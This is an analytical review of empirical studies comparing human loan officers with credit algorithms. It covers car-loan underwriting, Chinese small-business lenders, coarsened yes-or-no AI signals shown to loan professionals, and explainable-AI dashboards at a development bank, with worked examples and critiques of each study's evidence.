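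Only four of the twelve factors had a detectable effect in every check, even by a lenient standard: explanations of lawsuits or cash flow, customer officers in remote areas, being behind on approvals, and borrowers' unpaid loans elsewhere. The effect of a shared province disappeared when the researchers used actual profit. The effects of both fatigue measures were indistinguishable from zero in that check and in the third. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the third check gives weaker results, but their conclusion that the findings hold is too generous.

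The effects of a shared province, being behind on approvals and unpaid loans elsewhere were nearly the same among loans that did not default as in the full sample. An officer's contribution on those loans depends almost entirely on the amount lent and the interest rate, so much of the apparent harm must come from less profitable terms, not from lending to people who failed to repay.

Less profitable terms may have been sensible for borrowers with other debts. Suppose the algorithm recommends 100,000 yuan, but the officer lends 60,000 because the borrower already owes money elsewhere, and the borrower repays. The method counts the lost interest on the other 40,000 against the officer, without accounting for the possibility that the borrower would have defaulted on the larger loan.

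The four checks don't address Liu's remaining objection, that the data include only approved loans. Officers may approve an applicant with a poor risk score mainly when an explanation or a promise of family support is convincing. Applicants with unconvincing stories are then missing from the data, which probably makes soft information look more valuable than it is. Liu expects the opposite bias for personal ties and targets, so the data may understate their harm. The direction of the bias is unclear for algorithm aversion, because officers who distrust the algorithm may also reject applicants it would approve.

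Liu suggests that the researchers report the share of applicants whom the algorithm approved but officers rejected. A share below 5% would make the problem small, but 20% to 30% would call for much more caution. Liu also proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the algorithm's cut-off, who have almost the same risk score but receive opposite recommendations.

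## Automated and human underwriting compared on car loans

A large US car-loan company let an algorithm handle half of its applications alone. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared the algorithm's results with those of the company's human underwriters, who assess applications and set loan terms. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. These results came from loans the algorithm actually handled, whereas Chen and colleagues could only estimate what the Chinese lender would have earned under an algorithm's terms.

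### Bidding for loans at car dealerships

The company lends mainly to people with poor credit records and buys its loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. An early draft of the paper, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), describes how a dealer sends a customer's loan application to several lenders. Those willing to lend offer terms, and the dealer takes the most profitable offer that the customer will accept. The company typically competes with three to ten other lenders. A higher interest rate earns it more on each loan but makes its offer less likely to win.

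Starting in 2013, the company assigned each application at random, with equal probability, to the algorithm or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans, according to the 2021 conference slides by Jansen and colleagues. Dealers and borrowers did not know about the experiment.

The algorithm was fairly simple. It entered the applicant's risk factors into an equation the company had derived from a regression, as Jansen and colleagues explain in their online appendix. The human underwriters worked without the algorithm. They used written guidelines to assign each borrower to a risk tier and chose an interest rate to match.

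### Higher profit and fewer defaults

Jansen and colleagues measured profit as a share of what the company paid for the loan. If it pays a dealer $17,500 for a loan and receives payments with a present value of $22,000, its profit is 4,500/17,500, or 25.7%. The payments include anything the company recovers after a default, for example by selling the car.

| | Human underwriters | Difference with the algorithm |
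|---|---|---|
| Profit | 26.4% | +2.7 points |
| Default rate | 23.5% | −1.6 points |
| Interest rate | about 18.7% | +0.44 points |

About 41% of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so the researchers had to forecast the remaining payments. The forecasts do not explain the result. Among the 18,887 loans whose original term had passed, the algorithm's profit was 2.5 points higher.

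Some of the additional profit came from higher prices. On a 69-month loan, the average length in the draft, an extra 0.44 percentage points of interest adds about 1.7% of the amount borrowed to the total payments if the borrower makes all of them. Many borrowers default or repay early, so the actual gain was smaller. Lenders usually charge riskier borrowers higher rates, but here defaults fell while rates rose, so the algorithm must also have been better at choosing borrowers or at matching the price to the risk.

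The algorithm probably earned more per application as well as per loan. The algorithm and the human underwriters each produced about half of the loans, and the loans were of similar size, so the higher profit per loan does not seem to come from making fewer loans. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the company sent more business to the algorithm towards the end of the period.

### Risky and complex loans

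The human underwriters did worst with the riskiest borrowers, while the algorithm's results were fairly stable. The approximate profit rates below come from the researchers' regressions, which divide borrowers into quarters by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio.

| Borrowers | Human underwriters | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest credit scores | 27.5% | 29.4% | 1.9 points |
| Lowest credit scores | 24.3% | 28.4% | 4.1 points |
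| Lowest debt-to-income ratios | 26.7% | 28.0% | 1.3 points |
| Highest debt-to-income ratios | 25.6% | 29.2% | 3.6 points |

According to the paper's abstract, performance is similar on low-risk, less complex loans. In this breakdown, the gap is much smaller for safer borrowers but does not disappear.

Jansen and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to people's limited capacity to process information. To test this, they measured a loan's complexity by how far a model's prediction of default tends to be from the outcome, which they estimated from more than 15 years of loans made before the experiment. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 borrowers a 5% probability of default. It is off by 0.05 for the 95 who repay and by 0.95 for the 5 who default, an average error of 0.095. For borrowers with a 40% probability, it is 0.48.

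Complexity in this sense rises with risk until the probability of default reaches 50%, so the two are hard to separate. When the researchers adjusted for the probability of default, the algorithm's advantage still grew with complexity, and the probability then had no detectable effect on that advantage. This supports their explanation, but the adjustment assumed that risk has a linear effect, so it may not have removed all of risk's influence.

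The guidelines could also have caused the decline. A few tiers may be adequate for a borrower with a good score, a steady income and little debt. They lose more information when a borrower has a low score but a large down payment, or a past bankruptcy but a long time in the same job. Even a capable underwriter who follows the guidelines will then set a poor price.

### Loans just below the 125% threshold

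The second proposed cause is a conflict of interest. According to the early draft, underwriters earn a monthly commission and must win auctions to make loans. They may therefore offer lower rates than the company would want.

Jansen and colleagues looked for this conflict at a threshold in the company's rules, a loan-to-value ratio of 125% (for example, a $25,000 loan for a car worth $20,000). Above that ratio, high-risk borrowers need an exception and have to pay a higher interest rate. An underwriter who wants to win as many loans as possible should therefore make attractive offers to high-risk borrowers just below the threshold.

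The share of loans from human underwriters jumped just below the threshold. Their borrowers there also had lower credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies than the underwriters' other loans nearby would predict. Within 36 months, these loans defaulted 9.2 percentage points more often than the algorithm's. For other loans with ratios between 122.5% and 127.5%, the difference was only 1.2 points. The gap in profit was 7.5 points just below the threshold and 2.3 points elsewhere in this range.

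Human underwriters also charged these borrowers too little. Among loans with ratios between 124% and 126%, the humans' rates were 0.17 points lower than the algorithm's for loans above the threshold and 0.44 points lower for loans at or below it. The researchers found no sign that inflated car values helped borrowers get under the threshold more often with human underwriters.

This is good evidence that the human process priced loans badly near the threshold, but weaker evidence that commissions were the reason. If a tier's rate suits borrowers with a 20% probability of default, it is too low for those at 25%. Competitors with finer pricing will charge the riskier group more, so the company will win many of those loans and lose money on some. This could happen even if the underwriters earned a fixed salary and followed the guidelines.

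The experiment thus compares two complete systems, one in which people who follow tiered guidelines and earn a commission set the terms, and one in which an equation sets them. A lender could perhaps get part of the gain by giving its staff finer price tables or changing how it pays them.

### Why the experiment does not test advice

The underwriters in this experiment made offers without seeing the algorithm's assessment, unlike the officers at the lender Chen and colleagues studied. The results therefore show what the company gained by replacing its underwriters, not what they would have done with the algorithm's help. Testing that would have required a third random group of applications, in which underwriters saw the algorithm's proposed terms and could change them.

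It is hard to predict how this third group would have performed. In the experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, officers' final decisions were better than the algorithm's. If the car-loan underwriters had seen the equation's price, they might have made fewer mistakes on complex applications. But if commissions were the main problem, they could have used their discretion to lower rates and win more auctions.

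The underwriters may also have had little useful soft information. They dealt with the dealer, who sometimes passed on details that helped the customer get credit. A dealer wants the sale to go through, so these details are less trustworthy than what an officer learns by questioning an applicant. The human underwriters' interest rates varied slightly more than the algorithm's among loans with similar recorded characteristics. The extra variation could reflect information from dealers or inconsistency.

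The data also end before the COVID-19 pandemic. Khoei (2026) proposes that people can protect a lender when conditions differ from those in a model's training data. Khoei found that during the pandemic, default rates on automatically underwritten car loans worsened substantially relative to those on loans underwritten by people, particularly among riskier borrowers. Automation had gained most on these borrowers in the earlier experiment. A lender that automates such loans may therefore still need staff who can take over in a crisis.

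### A machine-learning rule against Chinese loan officers

Liu's study of a Chinese small-business lender, which appeared in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2022, also compares people with an algorithm they did not see. Liu had no random assignment to an algorithm and instead reallocated the officers' loan sizes on paper. The result depended heavily on the type of model:

| Basis for the loan sizes | Profit as a share of the amount lent |
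|---|---|
| Linear regression | 13.5% |
| Officers' actual decisions | 15.6% |
| Boosted decision trees | 21.5% |

Boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The officers had soft information that neither model had, but they still did much worse than the boosted trees.

Having more data explains little of the trees' advantage over the officers. Liu retrained the model every month, using only loans from earlier months, and it overtook the officers in the sixth month. It also outperformed them when Liu trained a separate version on each officer's own past loans.

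To find where the officers and the model disagreed, Liu used each one's ranking to sort borrowers into ten equal groups, from least to most profitable. The officers had not ranked borrowers, so Liu inferred their ranking from the loan sizes they approved. A borrower who asked for a large loan and received a small one ranked low. The two rankings differed by more than one group for 74% of borrowers, and by more than five groups for 22%.

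Human underwriters were about as good as the model at telling apart borrowers in the middle groups but far worse at the extremes, where the borrowers they ranked worst were as profitable as those they ranked best. This is a concern for a lender that relies on officers to catch its riskiest applicants.

### Alarming figures

Many of the large disagreements involved a striking piece of bad news, such as a steep fall in cash flow. Liu counted a borrower as having such news if at least one accounting figure was among the worst 5% for all borrowers. This was true of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who did not, so such news alone should multiply the odds of default by about 1.8. Officers reacted too strongly and gave these borrowers smaller loans than the model's ranking justified, an error that did not shrink with experience.

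The same figures also led officers to find useful soft information. Officers spent 77 minutes on such applications, compared with 68 on others, and the part of their decisions that hard information could not explain predicted repayment better.

Liu explains this with a small mathematical model. An officer sees a figure x, measured as its distance from the average, but does not know how reliable it is. The random noise in the figure has a variance σ², which is equally likely to be high or low. A phone call at cost C reveals which it is. The officer should make the call if

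x² × Var(1 / (1 + σ²)) > C

Here 1 / (1 + σ²) is the weight the officer should give the figure, and Var is the variance of that weight. Suppose the weight is 0.5 for a reliable figure and 0.2 for an unreliable one, which gives a variance of 0.0225. If a call is worth making only when its benefit exceeds 0.05, the officer should not call when x is 1, because the benefit is 0.0225, but should call when x is 2, because the benefit is 0.09.

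A lender could hide alarming figures from loan officers to stop them from overreacting, but the officers would then lose a helpful signal about whom to call. The lender may do better to use the algorithm to assess the figures and ask the officers to find out what caused them.

### Training a model on the best officers' loans

Liu also tested a way to combine the strengths of officers and algorithms. In the 2020 dissertation version of the study, Liu measured each officer's skill at using soft information by how well the unexplained part of the officer's decisions predicted repayment. Liu then divided the training loans into three groups by the officer's skill and trained a model on each group.

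The model trained on the most skilled officers' loans outperformed the one trained on all the loans, despite having far fewer examples. Liu attributes this to a link between soft and hard information, since officers often call because of something in the file. A model trained on the loans of officers who use these calls well can give more weight to the recorded facts that go with useful soft information.

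Liu describes the result as better than people or machines working alone, but no officer takes part in the new lending decision. An algorithm still decides alone, with better training data, so the result does not show whether an officer should override a recommendation. It does give lenders a reason to keep officers who are good at acquiring soft information, even if they handle hard information poorly.

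### Officers who earned more than they cost

James Wang (2014), in *Why hire loan officers*, reached a more favourable conclusion about officers at a Chinese lender. Wang studied about 32,000 borrowers who took unsecured loans between 2010 and 2013. The lender fixed the interest rate and term, and officers chose the loan amount after reading the whole file, including financial statements, references, notes and photographs.

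Wang compared the officers' profits with those of an algorithm that had only hard information. The average officer earned the lender just over $35 more per loan than the algorithm, although some officers did worse than the algorithm. Officers cost the lender about $11 per application, which Wang calculated by dividing annual pay of about $7,500 by 700 applications. If officers refused many applications, the cost per loan granted was higher than $11 and the return on their pay was correspondingly lower.

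In a later paper, *Screening soft information* (2020), Wang estimates that the typical loan officer was overconfident, acting as though soft information revealed more than it did. Officers also differed in how well they judged borrowers. They still added value over benchmarks that ignored soft information.

The officers also had a score, the lender's own measure of credit quality. Wang therefore presents the comparison as one between officers using credit scores and credit scores alone. Compared with the car-loan experiment and Liu's study, this is closer to a lender giving officers an algorithm's assessment. But the officers never saw the separate algorithm that Wang used as a benchmark.

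### Two different lenders

The two Chinese studies look similar enough to raise the question of whether they share data. Both concern unsecured loans of fixed price, random assignment of applications to officers, and files with photographs. The number 32,000 even appears in both, though in Liu's study it is the number of applications per year. The details show that the lenders were almost certainly different:

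| | Liu | James Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2011–2015, the lender's entire history | 2010–2013 |
| Annual interest rate | 24–25% for all borrowers | 48% on the most common loan |
| Internal risk score | None | Yes |
| Hard information | 70 variables | More than 700 data points |
| Average loan | About $8,000 | Just over $5,000 |

The strongest evidence that the studies used different lenders is that Liu's lender did not yet exist when Wang's data begin. The studies could therefore disagree because the lenders differed. For instance, Wang's officers may have been more skilled, or their score may have helped them use hard information better.

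### The choice of benchmark

The benchmarks could also explain much of the disagreement. In Liu's study, the officers beat the linear regression by 2.1 points but trailed boosted trees by 5.9 points on the same loans. If Liu had tried only the linear regression, the study would have supported Wang's conclusion.

Wang argued that a better algorithm was unlikely to change the result, because the benchmark already had an unfair advantage. Wang had calibrated it on the same repayments it then predicted, while a real lender can only use past loans. This gives the benchmark a strong advantage over a similar algorithm trained on past loans, but a more flexible one could still predict better.

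An invented example shows why. Borrowers fall into four groups of equal size:

| | Retail business | Other business |
|---|---|---|
| College degree | 10% default | 30% default |
| No college degree | 30% default | 10% default |

On average, 20% of borrowers default whether or not they have a degree, and whether or not they work in retail. A model that adds up the separate effects of education and industry will therefore predict 20% for everyone, even if its developers fit it to these loans. A decision tree can separate all four groups by splitting borrowers by education and then by industry. An officer who has noticed the pattern would predict defaults better than the additive model but add nothing to the decision tree.

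The US company's regression equation is evidence that a simple model does not always do worse than people. The underwriters it was compared with had coarse guidelines and second-hand information from dealers, whereas Liu's officers could question applicants themselves. To find out whether Wang's officers had an advantage over the best available algorithm, a researcher could train boosted trees on the lender's earlier loans and repeat the comparison on its later ones.

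## Loan specialists shown a risk score or a yes-or-no signal

The human underwriters in the car-loan experiment decided without seeing the algorithm's assessment. A lender that does show its officers an assessment can display the risk score itself or only whether the score passes a cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that professionals who judged past loans made more correct decisions with a yes-or-no signal than with the score, even though an officer who sees the score can work out which side of the cut-off it falls on. Coarsening means sorting detailed values into a few categories.

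The score in their study is the probability that an applicant will repay on time, so a high score is good news.

### Why less information can help

Someone who combines the algorithm's score with their own impression in the wrong way makes mistakes only over a range of scores, between the point where they start to approve and the point where they should. A yes-or-no signal merges this range with neighbouring scores that the person already handles correctly.

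In an invented example, correct approvals and correct refusals are worth the same, so a loan specialist should approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay. The algorithm's score estimates the chance of repayment using everything in the application, and the specialist knows nothing more, so they should approve applicants who score above 50%. But the specialist gives their own estimate 70% of the weight and the score 30%, a case of naive advice weighting. If their own estimate is 40%, the combined estimate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3s, where s is the score. It reaches 50% only when s is at least 73.3%, so the specialist wrongly refuses applicants who score between 50% and 73.3%.

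Now suppose the lender shows only "yes" for scores above 50% and "no" for the rest. Scores average 80% in the yes group and 30% in the no group, and the specialist treats each signal as its group's average score. A yes gives a combined estimate of 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52%, and a no gives 37%. The specialist therefore approves every yes and refuses every no, which is the best rule available. Scores just above 50% now lead to approval because the specialist can't distinguish them from the stronger scores in the yes group.

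With other starting estimates, hiding the score can make no difference or do harm:

| Specialist's own estimate | Decision when shown the score | Decision when shown yes or no | Effect of hiding the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Refuses everyone | Refuses everyone | None |
| 36% | Approves from 82.7% | Refuses everyone | Worse |
| 40% | Approves from 73.3% | Follows the signal | Better |
| 55% | Approves from 38.3% | Follows the signal | Better |
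| 60% | Approves from 26.7% | Approves everyone | Worse |

At 36%, a yes signal raises the combined estimate only to 49.2%, so the specialist now refuses even applicants with excellent scores. The overall effect depends on how many applicants fall into each row.

### Where to put the cut-off

For any cut-off t, a specialist approves after a yes if their own estimate r is at least r₁(t), and after a no only if r is at least a higher threshold, r₀(t). In the example, these thresholds are 37.1% and 58.6%. Specialists whose estimates lie between the two follow the signal, and the others ignore it.

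Moving the cut-off changes both which applicants get a yes and which specialists follow the signal. With a cut-off of 70%, applicants who get a yes might have an average score of 85%. That would raise the combined estimate of the specialist whose own estimate is 36% to 50.7%, enough to approve. But applicants with scores between 50% and 70% would then wrongly get a no.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best single cut-off, t\*, is approximately the one that a decision-maker using only the AI would choose. Let v(r, s) be the expected value of approving an applicant, given both estimates. The AI-only cut-off t̂ is the score at which approval breaks even on average for someone who doesn't know r:

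E[v(r, t̂)] = 0

The distance between the two cut-offs is then at most Cε, where C is a constant and ε is small under two conditions:

- A small change in the cut-off must barely change who follows the signal. Formally, |r′ⱼ(t̂)| × g(rⱼ(t̂)) ≤ ε for both r₀ and r₁, where r′ is how fast each limit moves with the cut-off and g is the density of specialists' estimates there.
- Approval at the cut-off must be worth about the same in the cases where specialists follow the signal as in all cases, with a difference of at most ε.

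The first assumption is plausible because few people would treat a cut-off of 52% very differently from one of 50%. The second could fail if specialists mostly ignored the signal in one direction, for instance by approving applicants they had good private reasons to trust. The proof also assumes that the expected value is a concave function of the cut-off, which rules out several separate peaks.

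If the specialist knows nothing beyond the score, the second condition holds automatically and t̂ is the break-even probability of repayment. For a lender that gains 10 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default, that is 60/70, or 85.7%. Such a lender would approve far too many people if it used the 50% cut-off from the example.

If the lender knew the specialist's own estimate in each case, it could always find a cut-off for the yes-or-no signal that improved on showing the score to a specialist who would misuse it. In practice the lender doesn't know those estimates, so the theorem does not prove that the signal beats the score, and the lender has to test the signal on real people.

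*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows when merging scores into categories can fully correct biased updating. The categories must be safe, meaning that people make the best decision in each one despite their bias, and lossless, meaning that merging the scores loses none of their value for the decision. The two categories in the example are safe for the specialist at 40% but not for the one at 36%. Braghieri also finds that biased updating is hardest to correct in the decisions where information is most valuable. The paper applies the theory to AI-assisted lending.

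### An experiment with 149 professionals

In October and early November 2024, 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States completed Dreyfuss and Hoong's online experiment. The participants had worked with loans for 12 years on average. The researchers recruited about two-thirds of them through LinkedIn and Indeed, and most of the rest through Prolific, a platform for recruiting people for paid research.

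Each participant judged 10 practice applications and then 50 more, all from the multinational lender Home Credit. The simplified applications showed the loan amount, yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in their current job. The researchers trained the algorithm on data from about 300,000 applicants. Given one borrower who repaid on time and one who did not, it would score the first higher 79% of the time. Participants knew how accurate the algorithm was, what share of applicants repaid, and that it had used all the information they could see.

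The 50 decisions came in five blocks of ten, in random order. In one block participants saw only the application, and in another they also saw the algorithm's probability of repayment. In the other three they saw whether this probability was above or below a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. Participants earned $0.10 for each correct decision, plus a fixed payment of $16 to $40. Because correct approvals and correct refusals paid the same, the theory predicted that the 50% cut-off would work best.

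| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and probability | 69.8% |
| Application and yes or no at 30% | 68.8% |
| Application and yes or no at 50% | 73.8% |
| Application and yes or no at 70% | 66.6% |

With the 50% signal, participants were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the probability and 6 points more accurate than without AI (the standard error of each difference is 1.7). They also took about 3 seconds (7%) less per application than with the probability. The poor results at 30% and 70% suggest that a simple signal helps only if the cut-off is in the right place.

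The yes-or-no signal's advantage over the probability is less certain than its advantage over no AI. It falls to 2.9 points after adjusting for differences between applications. Among participants from LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted difference is 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.8. The standard errors appear to treat all 7,450 decisions as independent, although each person made 50 of them.

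### Still worse than the algorithm alone

Following the algorithm at the 50% cut-off would have produced 82% correct decisions. This is also the ideal result in the experiment, because participants had nothing useful to add. Dreyfuss and Hoong's introduction puts the improvement over the probability at 40% of the gap to this ideal, but their own figures give about a third:

(73.8 − 69.8) / (82 − 69.8) = 33%

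Even the 82% figure is approximate. The regression statistics suggest that everyone judged the same 50 or so applications, in which case 82% means 41 correct decisions out of 50. A different set of 50 applications could easily have given a result several points higher or lower.

Participants with the best signal still made the correct decision 8 percentage points less often than the algorithm. If 30% of their overrides were correct, they must have overridden about one in five of its recommendations.

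A lender free to automate these decisions would have done better without people making them. Dreyfuss and Hoong respond that legal liability and fair-lending rules give US lenders strong reasons to keep a person in charge of larger consumer loans, such as mortgages. Their signal is meant for those lenders.

### Which decisions improved

The yes-or-no signal helped most near the cut-off, as the theory predicts. For applicants with scores from 34% to 66%, participants decided correctly 66% of the time with the 50% signal and 58% of the time with the probability. For higher scores, the difference was less than 3 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from fewer wrongful rejections, which fell from 15.2% to 11.8% of all decisions, while bad approvals fell from 14.9% to 13.3%.

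For most applications, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's signal, so the researchers could examine how people combined the two. They found that participants put too much weight on their own judgement. With the 50% signal, participants tended to follow the algorithm when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and to ignore it outside this range.

A separate quiz gives some support to this explanation. Participants estimated the chance that a bicycle was defective after a human inspector had marked it as defective, and again after an equally accurate AI had done so. The 36 participants who gave the AI's verdict the most weight relative to the inspector's did no better with the 50% signal than with the probability, while the other 113 did 4.4 points better with the signal. We would expect this if the signal mainly helps people who trust algorithms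 too little, though the difference between the groups is only about twice its standard error.

When participants could choose their assistance for two final decisions, 69 chose the probability, 45 a yes-or-no signal and 35 no AI. Those who wanted a yes-or-no signal often set its cut-off above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest as an explanation that lenders train their staff to look for clearly good applicants. If so, a lender that let officers choose their own cut-offs might wrongly reject more applicants.

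### Gender, experience and confidence

The 50% signal seemed to help some participants more than others. The table shows the signal's advantage in percentage points, adjusted for differences between applications. The researchers measured confidence as the number of extra decisions participants expected to get right if they saw the application as well as the probability, compared with the probability alone.

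| Participants | Advantage over no AI | Advantage over the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Women | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Less experienced | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| More experienced | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Less confident in their own information | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| More confident in their own information | 4.2 | 2.0 |

Only one of these differences between groups is statistically significant, the difference between men and women in their advantage over no AI. The researchers divided participants by ten characteristics in all, so one or two such differences could easily arise by chance.

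Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute the gender difference to men's greater willingness to rely on AI, and write that men and women were about equally accurate without it. But in the simple averages, men started from a lower level, which may be why they improved more. Without AI, women decided correctly 69.7% of the time and men 65.3%. With the 50% signal, both decided correctly about 75% of the time. The experiment gives a lender no good reason to show men and women different signals.

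### Personal cut-offs and the follow-up trial

A specialist who tends to ignore the algorithm may need a stronger yes, like the one at 36% in the invented example, who would approve only with the 70% cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore estimated the best cut-off for each participant. In their model, a participant approves when

α + r + βm + noise ≥ 0

where m is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, α is the person's general leaning towards approval and β is the weight they give the signal. These numbers determine when the person follows the signal, since r₀ = −α and r₁ = −α − β.

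Ten decisions per condition are too few to estimate α and β reliably for one person, so the researchers used a hierarchical model, which supplements each person's data with the pattern among similar participants. They then simulated each participant's decisions on 1,000 other applications. The 50% cut-off was best for 55% of participants, the 70% cut-off for 30% and the 30% cut-off for 15%. They predicted that giving each person their best cut-off would raise accuracy by 2.5 points over using 50% for everyone.

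That gain exists only in the simulation. If the model of how people decide is wrong, choosing the cut-off with the highest predicted accuracy for each person will tend to exaggerate the benefit.

Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a trial to test the idea on 200 to 300 loan officers, underwriters and processors. In the first stage, every participant works under five conditions, which provide the data for setting personal cut-offs. In the second, half receive a personal cut-off, a quarter receive the 50% cut-off, and a quarter receive whatever worked best on average in the first stage. Without this last group, personal cut-offs could look good merely because 50% was a poor choice for everyone.

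The trial was due to end on June 14, 2025, but there are no published results. The registry entry, last updated two weeks before that date, describes the trial as ongoing. A later seminar abstract for *Calibrated Coarsening* mentions only that personal signals "can further improve outcomes". Ruru Hoong's MIT Sloan staff page lists a September 2025 version of the original paper but no separate paper on the trial.

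A gain of 2.5 points would also be hard to detect. The first experiment had 1,490 decisions per condition, and the trial would need roughly three times as many to detect that gain reliably.

### When the officer knows something the algorithm does not

The experiment's main limitation is that participants had no useful information beyond the algorithm's, so their own estimates did not help predict repayment once the score was known. Any change that made them follow the algorithm more often would therefore tend to raise accuracy, even if the same change would stop a well-informed officer from correcting the algorithm's mistakes. Officers corrected some of those mistakes in the microloan experiment that ASU News reported on.

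A yes-or-no signal could prevent such corrections because an officer needs the score to judge how much evidence an override requires. Suppose a lender gains 10 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default, and two applicants have default risks of 20% and 40%. The officer learns a fact about each applicant that halves the odds of default, which lowers the risks to 11.1% and 25%. An officer who sees the scores approves only the first applicant, for an expected profit of 2.2. If the officer sees only "no" for both, the two applicants look the same. Approving both brings a combined expected loss of 5.3, and refusing both gives up the profitable loan.

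The yes-or-no signal also doesn't show which applications are close to the cut-off, where a phone call is most likely to change the decision. An officer with limited time would have to investigate every "no" or pick a few at random.

Other experiments give mixed evidence about simplified signals. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no benefit from them in fact-checking. The participants in that study were not specialists, and the simplified signal gave the average score in each range instead of a yes or no. In a lending experiment by Alex Chan, explanations of the AI's predictions complemented participants' private information and made their decisions more accurate, although participants undervalued the explanations. This suggests caution about withholding detail from officers who have private information, but Chan's result concerns explanations, not scores.

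A signal with three categories might keep some of the benefit while marking the borderline cases. The automated systems that the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac provide to lenders already sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". The instructions for the follow-up trial include a three-category signal, with cut-offs at 50% and 70%. In July 2025, Dreyfuss and Hoong were running further experiments to test the main limitation by giving participants information the AI lacks, such as interviews.

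## Bank managers shown predictions about their own loans

Dreyfuss and Hoong's participants judged applicants they knew only from a short file. Staff who manage a loan for years know far more about it, which may give them good reasons to disagree with an algorithm but may also make them attached to their own view. Carter and Hersh (2022) studied such staff at a large bank in *Explainable AI Helps Bridge the AI Skills Gap*. They surveyed 685 analysts, managers and other employees before and after showing them a machine-learning model's predictions on a dashboard. They also gave explanations of the predictions to some of the managers and analysts, chosen at random.

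The bank had already granted the loans, so staff had no recommendation to follow or override. The model predicted whether a loan's final disbursement, the bank's last payment to the borrower, would be late. A borrower whose loan is late in this sense may still repay every instalment on time.

### Delays at a development bank

Carter and Hersh do not name the bank in their abstracts, but it was almost certainly the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends mainly to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. Carter's CV (2024) lists a job there as a data scientist from 2018 to 2020. The work included a $120,000 effort to predict delays in the bank's projects, with four data scientists and an outside economist.

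A development bank usually pays out a loan in stages, for example as a government builds a road, so a late final payment tends to mean the project is behind schedule. According to an IDB paper, *Why do some Development Projects Disburse Funds Faster than Others*, speed matters because projects that disburse faster are likely to achieve results sooner, and because borrowing countries need the money quickly in a crisis. The IDB disbursed $13.4 billion in 2020, 49% more than the year before.

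The model in the experiment was probably the one Carter described in a 2020 conference talk, *Predicting Project Delays at the Inter-American Development Bank Using R*. It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the data. The bank's tool also calculated a confidence interval for each prediction and showed staff the results in an interactive online display.

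Such a model has few past loans to learn from. *Why Is the Number of IDB Projects with Extensions beyond 24 Months Increasing?*, another IDB paper, presents an earlier statistical model that correctly classified 67% of 418 completed projects as having or not having a long extension. That may be only a small achievement, since always predicting "no long extension" would be right for 60% of projects if 60% had none. A manager at this bank had more reason to doubt a prediction than a loan officer whose lender trained its model on hundreds of thousands of consumer loans.

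### What the explanations looked like

*Will AI Accelerate the Intra-Firm Digital Divide?*, an April 2022 draft by Carter and Hersh, describes the explanations most fully. Some of the charts described the model as a whole. A variable-importance chart ranks the inputs by how much the predictions depend on them. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one input. To draw it, the software sets that input to the same value for every loan, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. The plot might show that the average predicted risk of delay rises from 30% to 55% as the wait for the first payment grows from 6 to 18 months.

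For each individual loan, staff saw a Shapley waterfall plot, which divides the gap between the average prediction and this loan's prediction among the facts about the loan. The contribution of a fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of facts, v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the facts in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, the software adds the facts one at a time, notes how much the prediction moves when it adds fact i, and averages this over all possible orders.

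Suppose the average loan has a 40% predicted risk of delay. Knowing only that a project started slowly raises the prediction to 55%, knowing only its country raises it to 50%, and knowing both raises it to 75%.

| Order | Added by the slow start | Added by the country |
|---|---|---|
| Slow start first | 15 points | 20 points |
| Country first | 25 points | 10 points |
| Average | 20 points | 15 points |

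The waterfall plot starts at 40%, adds 20 points for the slow start and 15 for the country, and ends at 75%. A manager can see which factors the model used and notice that it omitted, for example, a contractor's recent resignation. The bars show how the model calculated its prediction, but they do not identify causes. If slow starts happen because a ministry is understaffed, making the next project's first payment sooner will not prevent a delay.

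Bars of this kind can also show when a prediction is close. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) used one colour for facts that pointed to a high income and another for facts that pointed to a low income, so participants could work out the prediction by comparing the total length of each colour. When the totals are nearly equal, a small error in the model could reverse its prediction.

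In their December 2022 version, Carter and Hersh add that the explanations came with measures of the model's performance. Staff who received both may therefore have responded to these measures and paid little attention to the Shapley bars. Separating the two effects would have required another randomly assigned group that saw only the performance measures.

### Most managers kept their view

The only available finding on how many managers changed their minds comes from Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), whose *Managers versus Machines* summarises a 2020 version of Carter and Hersh's study with the words "most managers do not change their beliefs". The summary is probably reliable, because Harding and Vasconcelos thank Hersh for conversations about their work, and Chapman University's *Dr. Jonathan Hersh* lists two papers by Harding and Hersh. Neither the summary nor the two abstracts from 2022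 include a percentage.

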